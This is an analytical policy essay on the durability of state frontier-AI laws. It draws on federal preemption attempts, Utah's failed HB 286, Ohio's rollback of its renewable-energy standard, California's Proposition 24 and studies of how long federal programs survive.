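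The technology industry has less to gain from a federal floor, because every state could still add duties and the rules would remain inconsistent. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants a single national approach because he says conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small companies. The group's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, so it is less convincing than the concern about inconsistent rules.

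| Date | Attempt | Legal status by December 2026 | Intended effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Removed from the bill by the Senate | Suspension of enforcement |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but binds only federal officials | Lawsuits and lost grants |
| March 2026 | White House framework | A request to Congress | Replacement by a light federal standard |
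| June 2026 | Three-year freeze | A draft, replaced by a narrower bill | Federal duties instead, for three years |
| July 2026 | FTC statement | A proposal | Little, because it concerns altered outputs |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | A bill in committee | Permanent replacement by stricter federal duties |
| November 2026 | Floor preemption | An outline without full text | Replacement of weaker duties only |

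Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January, enough to pass Trahan's version without Republican votes. They will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Trump, who has said there must be one federal standard, could then veto the bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including some Republicans in each chamber. Democrats therefore need Republican support to enact a federal floor, though they can easily block a ceiling.

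Schruers, Butler and the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia debated the bill in Washington on December 1. None of them predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year, though Schruers expected some movement (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The White House memo on Utah's bill

The White House can help stop a state bill even with no law backing its opposition, as it did with Fiefia's AI Transparency Act, HB 286. The bill used the same thresholds as the California and New York laws. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could be expected to access. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting dangers could have sued.

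A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House sent a memo to the state Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore Jr., saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The memo gave no reasons. Broadband Breakfast says the bill died in the Senate, NPR says it never got a vote, and Keith says Fiefia withdrew it. These accounts are partly compatible if NPR meant a vote by a full chamber.

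Fiefia blames the administration. The memo may have mattered less than the lobbying before it, since he told NPR he had already heard the White House's concerns and was not very surprised. Other opponents may have played a part too, but the unanimous committee vote suggests the bill had support in Utah.

Calling HB 286 "unfixable" is hard to reconcile with the administration's stated policy. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state not to enact child safety protections, and HB 286 contained some. The White House could have asked Fiefia to keep the child protection plan and drop the rest.

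HB 286 doesn't count as a reversal because the legislature never passed it. Fiefia opposed the White House but still beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027. Utah lawmakers are also considering whether to require audits, which could make the next version stricter. But Fiefia told the Washington panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he might accept a strong federal law on the main subject of his bill.

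The other documented case is in Florida, where Speaker Daniel Perez cited Trump's position when the House refused to advance an AI bill. The evidence of federal influence is weaker there, because Perez may have had other reasons and no White House memo about the bill has become public. Legislators who drop a bill after a private phone call leave even less evidence, so the number of bills dropped under federal pressure could be higher than the documented cases suggest.

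### States that legislated anyway

Even after Trump's order, state lawmakers, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois frontier law, dismissed the threat, saying "we're pretty independent." In Connecticut, Lamont signed SB 5 despite the order and a letter from CCIA asking him to veto it.

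Several Republican-led states also passed AI laws in 2026. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska restricted chatbots, mostly to protect children. State Senator Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania Republican who has her own chatbot bill, told NPR that she was only "mildly interested" in federal plans because Congress takes too long. Texas State Senator Angela Paxton, also a Republican, said she would welcome strong federal legislation but wanted states to keep the power to pass laws until Congress passed it.

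Republican legislators could support these chatbot laws without opposing the president, because the White House had said it would leave child safety alone. The laws are therefore weak evidence of independence from him. A frontier bill in a Republican-controlled legislature is a better test, and Utah's bill failed. Illinois Republicans voted almost unanimously for a frontier bill, but they are in the minority and could not have blocked it.

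Federal pressure seems to have worked mainly through party loyalty. It had little visible effect on Democratic legislatures that wanted rules for frontier AI, though the Justice Department's role in xAI's lawsuit may have hurried Colorado's repeal of its broader AI law. Federal pressure also can't explain the earlier reversals, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while Biden's executive order was still in force, and Colorado postponed that law four months before Trump signed his own order.

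### Correlated risks

People who see state law as a backup for federal policy usually assume that the two fail independently. On that assumption, if federal protection had a hypothetical 50 percent chance of disappearing over the next few years and a state's protection had a 20 percent chance, the chance of losing both would be 10 percent.

If the state's risk is instead 35 percent when federal protection disappears and 5 percent when it survives, its overall risk is still 20 percent, but the chance of losing both protections rises to 17.5 percent. Someone who looked only at the state's record would see 20 percent in either case and could badly overestimate the backup's value.

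In Utah, the risks to federal and state rules seem to be linked, since the administration that revoked the federal reporting duty also opposed the state's replacement for it. But federal inaction may also encourage state lawmakers. Edly-Allen, Pennycuick and Fiefia all pressed ahead while Congress was failing to act, and Fiefia called the gridlock an "opportunity" for states. A federal retreat can therefore make state rules more likely in some states and less likely in others, so a group of states is a better backup than any single state.

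That advantage disappears if Congress preempts state law, because one statute would reach every state at once. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably impose stricter rules at first than the states have now. But the Commerce Department would set the minimum requirements for safety plans and could issue regulations raising the thresholds for coverage. A later administration could use that power to exempt most developers without asking Congress, and Section 9 would still prevent California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their own disclosure, audit and reporting duties. With floor preemption, the states could keep any duties stricter than the federal ones, and those duties would still bind developers if the Commerce Department weakened its rules.

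## Why state laws might outlast federal policy, and evidence from older laws

Unless Congress preempts their frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois will decide how long those laws last. The oldest has applied to developers for less than a year, which is too short to show how durable these laws are. There are general reasons both to expect and to doubt that state laws will outlast federal policy, and older energy and privacy laws offer a partial test of those reasons.

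### Votes, signatures and one-party states

A president can cancel an executive order by signing another one. President Trump revoked 91 of President Biden's orders in January and February 2025, 67 of them in a single order, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. The 2023 order on AI was one of the 67. Repealing a state statute normally requires majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

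But most executive orders last longer than that purge suggests. Presidents never formally revoked about three-quarters of the orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Many of those probably survived because no later president cared enough to cancel them. An order is more likely to be revoked when the other party wins the White House, so a policy's lifespan depends on who the next president is as well as on how hard the policy is to cancel.

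State laws have an advantage because one party can control a state government for longer than either party holds the White House. In September 2021, 38 states had a single party in control of the governorship and both legislative chambers, twice as many as in 1998. Democrats have had full control of California since 2011, and of New York, Illinois and Colorado since 2019, while the White House changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025.

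Party control does affect state policy. *Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) estimates the effect between 1936 and 2014, using close elections and other methods. Electing Democrats made policy more liberal, and the effect roughly doubled in recent decades. A state that stays with one party should therefore avoid the swings that come with a new majority. But the paper combines many policies into a single score, so it provides little evidence about a party weakening one of its own laws, as Democrats did in New York and Colorado.

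The remaining reason state laws might last is that opponents would have to win in several states. This argument is strongest for laws that require developers to publish information. If California repealed SB 53 in 2029, large developers would still have to publish safety plans under the New York and Illinois laws, and Californians could read them. The argument is weaker for whistleblower protections, because a worker in San Francisco gains little from a right that exists only in Illinois.

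The argument also assumes that the states' decisions are fairly independent, which is doubtful. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) found that political leaning has predicted which states introduce partisan laws since 1990. All three states with frontier AI laws are Democratic, and the laws share much of their text. An argument that persuades a judge or governor in one of these states could easily be reused in the others.

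States also follow each other in repealing or weakening laws. Craig Volden, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, found that states learn from policies that fail elsewhere only if they have highly professional legislatures, according to the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*. California, New York and Illinois all have such legislatures. If Illinois's audits turned out to be expensive and useless, the other two states would be right to learn from that. But lobbyists would also have a reason to describe any repeal as proof that the law had failed, even if it was repealed for another reason.

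### Fast legislatures and companies that can leave

A state can undo a law much faster than Congress can. Colorado's legislators replaced their 2024 AI Act within two weeks of introducing the new bill. Most state legislatures have no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote requirement, and in a state with one-party control there may be no organized opposition to slow a bill. Speed can also help a rule's supporters, as it did when California passed its privacy law in a week.

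A governor can also veto a bill passed by a majority from the governor's own party. So far this power has mostly worked against AI rules, because legislators were trying to add them. Once a rule is in force, a veto can protect it from repeal, as it did for a while in Ohio.

A large industry has more influence over a small state legislature than over Congress. Lobbying spending of $1 million comes to about $1,900 per member of Congress, but $10,000 per member of Colorado's 100-seat legislature. State legislators also tend to have fewer staff who can check a technical claim. California is a partial exception because its legislature has a large professional staff, but many of the companies are based there and matter to the state's budget.

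Companies can also threaten to move. Colorado's mayors and Connecticut's governor both worried about losing businesses. But moving would not necessarily exempt a company from a frontier law. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated in New York, so a developer that moved its headquarters from Manhattan to Texas would still have to comply unless it stopped serving New Yorkers, which would cost far more than publishing a safety plan. New York would still lose the jobs, however, and a governor might give way to prevent that.

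### Ohio's renewable-energy standard

Ohio's 2008 renewable-energy standard shows how a popular state law can erode. It required electricity suppliers to get a rising share of their power from renewable sources or pay a penalty. The legislature passed it almost unanimously as part of a broader bill, SB 221, which the Ohio Legislative Service Commission dates to July 31, 2008. The share was due to reach 12.5 percent in 2024.

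Six years later, legislators passed SB 310, which froze the standard's yearly targets for two years and moved the final one from 2024 to 2026. The law took effect in September 2014. According to EnergyPal's *Solar & Battery Regulation & Incentive Programs*, it also removed a requirement to buy some of the renewable power within Ohio. That change probably made the standard easier to attack later, since suppliers could meet it without supporting wind and solar businesses in the state.

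A legislative committee recommended in 2015 that the freeze continue indefinitely, according to EnergyBot's *Energy Efficiency Portfolio Standard*. The legislature passed a two-year extension in 2016, but Governor John Kasich, a Republican, vetoed it, and the targets became mandatory again in January 2017.

The rescue lasted two and a half years, until Kasich's Republican successor, Mike DeWine, signed House Bill 6 on July 23, 2019. The law charged electricity customers $150 million a year to subsidize two nuclear plants and $20 million a year to subsidize six solar projects, according to O'Donnell, Pirik and Vorys in *Ohio Enacts Sweeping Energy Legislation*. It also cut the renewable standard and set it to expire at the end of 2026.

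| Date | Decision | Who decided | Renewable target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Standard enacted | Republican legislature, Democratic governor | 12.5 percent by 2024 |
| 2014 | Two-year freeze | Republican legislature and governor | 12.5 percent by 2026 |
| 2016 | Longer freeze vetoed | Republican governor | No change |
| 2019 | House Bill 6 | Republican legislature and governor | 8.5 percent in 2026, then nothing |

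House Bill 6 cuts the renewable requirement for a supplier that sells a million megawatt-hours in 2026 from 125,000 megawatt-hours to 85,000. For the same sales in 2027, the requirement falls to zero, whereas it would have stayed at 125,000 under the Ohio Revised Code (2014), which applied the final target to every later year.

Republicans controlled both chambers in 2008, 2014 and 2019, so a new majority can't explain why the legislature turned against the law. The near-unanimous vote in 2008 didn't protect it, so SB 53's 37–0 vote in the California Senate is little assurance that SB 53 will last.

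House Bill 6 was the product of a bribery scheme. FirstEnergy, the utility whose affiliate owned the nuclear plants, admitted in 2021 that it had funded the $60 million scheme, which was led by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. According to AP's *Jury deliberating in corruption trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026), Householder used the money to elect allies and gain power, passed the bailout, and then defended it with a dirty-tricks campaign against a citizen referendum. A federal jury convicted him in 2023. He is serving 20 years, and FirstEnergy paid $230 million under its agreement with prosecutors, according to WVXU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026).

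The case against two former FirstEnergy executives is unresolved. Prosecutors accuse Chuck Jones and Michael Dowling of paying $4.3 million to bribe a man who was about to become the state's top utility regulator. The defense says the payment was a legitimate settlement and that the regulator, who has since died, was solely responsible for misusing it, according to AP's *Jury can’t reach verdict in corruption trial of 2 ex-FirstEnergy executives* (2026). The jury deadlocked in March 2026, and a grand jury indicted both men again in June.

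Exposing the bribery did not restore the renewable standard. Legislators repealed the nuclear bailout after Householder's arrest in 2020 but kept the bill's subsidies for two coal plants for years, according to the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Ohio lawmakers pass sweeping energy reform bill to encourage new power plants* (2025). The law that ended those subsidies took effect on August 14, 2025 (Ohio Senate, 2025), and the Ohio Revised Code (2025) from that day still has the reduced target of 8.5 percent. The need for a new vote is supposed to make statutes durable, but it also protects laws that weaken earlier statutes. If California's legislature ever cut duties from SB 53, supporters would need a new vote to restore them, even if the reasons for the cut proved false.

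Nobody has shown that bribery played any part in the changes to state AI laws, so the more useful comparison is with the 2014 freeze, which opponents won with lobbying and votes.

### How interest groups reverse a law

The political scientist Leah Stokes studied Ohio alongside Texas, Kansas and Arizona in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). Clean energy had stalled or gone backward in all four states, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Power Plays*. Stokes argues that a struggle between organized interest groups explains much of this, and that fossil fuel companies and electric utilities were central to that struggle.

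Stokes's argument starts from an older idea called policy feedback. A renewable standard creates customers for wind farms. Wind companies then hire workers, pay rent to landowners and make profits, which gives all of them a reason to defend the standard. If this group grows large enough, repealing the law becomes too damaging for politicians, a condition political scientists call lock-in. In *Short Circuiting Policy*, a review of the book, Giberson (2023) notes that Stokes sets out this theory and its opposite, retrenchment, before turning to the states.

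Stokes argues that opponents can break the cycle. A century-old utility starts with more money and closer ties to legislators than a wind company founded last year. If the utility acts early, it can weaken the law before the new industry is strong enough to fight back. It can also try to influence regulators, political parties and public opinion, or go to court.

Opponents may not fight a law at first, partly because they are unsure what it will do. Stokes calls this uncertainty the "fog of enactment". Utilities might accept a standard whose early targets are easy to meet, then organize against it once later targets begin to look expensive. Ohio fits this pattern well, since almost nobody voted against its standard in 2008 but the legislature froze it in 2014.

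She supports the argument by reconstructing what each group did in each state, using interviews and documents. It is harder to show that legislators would have acted differently without the pressure. A conservative legislator might have opposed a renewable mandate on principle, and a supporter in 2008 might sincerely have changed his mind about its cost. FirstEnergy's admission makes House Bill 6 an unusually clear case. The evidence is less direct in the other three states, where the rollbacks led to no indictments (Columbia University, 2020). In Kansas, for example, legislators made the renewable standard voluntary in 2015 by an ordinary vote.

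The book can't show how often state laws are weakened or repealed, because Stokes chose states where clean energy had suffered setbacks. California enacted a renewable standard in 2002 and has raised it several times. A study of four states like California would have found evidence of lock-in.

Opponents can use the same tactics against federal law. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to limit mercury, but utilities delayed the rules through legal battles until 2011, Stokes told UC Santa Barbara. Although Congress did not repeal the statute, power plants did not have to meet its limits for most of those 21 years.

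Frontier AI laws look weak in terms of policy feedback. SB 53 mostly makes companies publish documents, which helps researchers and journalists but gives no industry an income. The people it protects from a catastrophe don't know that they are the ones who benefit. The Illinois law is more promising in this respect because large developers will have to pay auditors every year from 2028, which will give auditing firms a financial reason to defend the requirement. The same incentive could lead them to defend audits that don't work. The law's opponents also already have money to spend, while auditors will have no clients under the law until 2028.

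### California's privacy law and Proposition 24

In California, supporters of a law can limit the legislature's power to change it by passing it as a ballot initiative. Under the state constitution, legislators can't amend or repeal a law passed this way unless voters approve the change or the initiative itself allows it. Ohio's constitution has no such rule.

The threat of a ballot initiative led California to pass its privacy law. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real-estate developer, paid for a campaign that collected more than 600,000 signatures to put a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by June 28, the deadline for withdrawal. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act that day with no votes against, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it hours later. The law gave people the right to learn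 what personal data a business held about them, have it deleted and stop its sale.

Technology companies disliked the bill but had good reason to prefer it to an initiative, which might have been nearly impossible to change. They could lobby the legislature to change a statute later. Within three months, legislators had postponed enforcement to as late as July 2020. In 2019 they exempted most data about employees for a year, and industry groups backed other bills that privacy advocates thought would have severely weakened the law.

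Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020 with 56 percent of the vote. It strengthened the privacy law and created an agency to enforce it. It also limited amendments to the law. The legislature can still pass them by a simple majority, but only if they are "consistent with" the initiative's purpose and further it. One of the initiative's stated purposes is that amendments should not weaken consumer privacy.

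The clause lets legislators add privacy rights with an ordinary bill but limits their power to weaken existing ones. If they voted to let businesses ignore requests to delete data, someone affected by the change could sue, and a judge would have to decide whether the amendment furthered the purpose of protecting privacy. If it didn't, the amendment would be void.

California courts have enforced this kind of limit before. Proposition 103, a 1988 insurance initiative, allowed only amendments that furthered its purposes. The legislature later exempted one type of insurer from the initiative's rate controls. In *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court gave the legislature the benefit of the doubt but still struck down the exemption.

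California's privacy law has survived for six years since Proposition 24 and has expanded. Its exemption for employee data expired in January 2023, after legislators failed to agree on an extension, so employees gained the same rights as customers. This is a single case, and California might have kept the law strong without the clause. The contrast with 2018 and 2019 is better evidence that the clause matters, because the legislature loosened the law in those years, when nothing prevented it from doing so.

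### What a ratchet costs when a rule is wrong

The same clause would protect a bad rule. Suppose voters had approved a frontier AI law that required a yearly audit of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and that had a similar limit on amendments. Ten years later, the models in ordinary office software might be trained with that much computing power, and auditors might find nothing wrong with them. Legislators could vote by simple majority to extend the audits to small, dangerous models, but to exempt the harmless ones, they would have to convince a court that the exemption furthered public safety, perhaps because it freed auditors to examine riskier models. If the court disagreed, only another statewide vote could remove the requirement.

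This drawback is larger for AI than for privacy. People will probably want to see or delete their data for much the same reasons in 2040, but a measure of computing power may be out of date in five years. SB 53 therefore requires yearly reviews of its definitions. A careful initiative could lock in the goal of a law, such as independent testing of dangerous models, and let an agency set the thresholds, but it would provide less protection as it left more to the agency.

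Proposition 24 restricts how the legislature can amend California's privacy statute, but it did not stop the state's privacy agency from narrowing its own draft rules under that statute. The agency did so in 2025 with its rules on automated decisions, after businesses complained about the cost and Newsom urged restraint. The narrower rules cover software that replaces human judgment and leave out many tools that only assist it.

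A state initiative also could not stop Congress from preempting the law. Few of the other states with AI laws could copy California. New York citizens cannot put a statute on the ballot, and Illinois allows initiatives only on a narrow set of constitutional questions. Colorado voters can pass statutes, but the legislature can amend them like any others.

### How long federal programs survive

Case studies don't show how common reversals are, but *After Enactment* (2010), by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, measured this for federal programs. The study followed all 2,059 federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and recorded when Congress ended or altered each one. It then estimated how the risk of either outcome changed with a program's age and with the number of seats that the party behind it had since lost.

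In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing, including a 1 percent chance of termination, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. If those rates held steady, about 90 percent of programs would still exist after a decade, but only 60 to 66 percent would exist unchanged. Counting only repeals would therefore miss most of these changes. In Ohio, for example, the standard remained law for 18 years, but legislators weakened it twice during that time.

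Programs were more likely to be ended when control of Congress changed. Terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration and again after Republicans won Congress in the 1990s. Spending on programs was also around 4 percent lower when the earlier majority party lost an average of 10 percent of its seats, according to the University of Chicago.

LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a similar pattern for major laws. In its data, important repeals from 1877 to 2012 came in bursts, mostly when the majority party was ideologically united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority. Long one-party control should therefore protect a state law from this kind of repeal, though not from the kind that ended Colorado's 2024 Act.

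After about ten years, programs became much less likely to die. Howell and Berry's explanation is that interest groups and agencies grow up around a program and defend it, which is another example of policy feedback. But part of the pattern could come from weak programs dying first. If 100 fragile programs each had a 10 percent chance of dying every year and another 100 never died, 5 percent of the 200 would die in the first year. After ten years, only about 35 fragile programs would remain, and the yearly death rate of the whole group would have fallen to 2.6 percent, although no program had become any safer. Keeping a young AI law alive for ten years would make it stronger if feedback explains the pattern, but if weak programs simply die first, the law's survival would only show that it was already strong.

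These rates are an imperfect guide to AI rules. Most of the programs spend money, so their recipients notice a cut immediately and complain to their representatives. A rule that imposes costs on a few large companies instead has concentrated opponents and scattered beneficiaries. For that reason, frontier AI laws should be at greater risk than the average federal program in its first decade.

### The gap in the state evidence

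No comparable study seems to exist for the states. Such a study would have to follow thousands of statutes in fifty legislatures from enactment to repeal and record every amendment that weakened or strengthened them. DellaVigna and Kim's data set covers 602 state policies over seven decades, but they used it to study how policies start and spread, not how long they last.

Under Texas's sunset process, a state agency expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Since 1977, a state commission has abolished 42 of the roughly 600 agencies it reviewed, or 7 percent, and merged another 54, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs*. The group wants Congress to adopt a similar system, so it has no reason to understate the number of closures. Legislators nearly always keep an agency even when expiry is the default. This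 evidence may apply better to New York's new AI office, which will also have staff and premises, than to California's SB 53, which created no agency.

Among state referendums since 1900 that were decided by 2.5 percentage points or less, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in place a century later, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. The two groups started with almost equal support, so most of the gap is probably due to the result of the vote itself.

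In those figures, a policy counts as surviving if some version of it remains, so a law could qualify even after legislators removed half its duties. The most likely reason policies persist also applies poorly to AI. After a referendum, most people stop thinking about the issue and politicians move on, leaving the law alone. Policies that keep attracting attention are less likely to last. A frontier AI law passed in 2025 or 2026 is unlikely to be forgotten soon, because companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on elections and new models arrive every few months.
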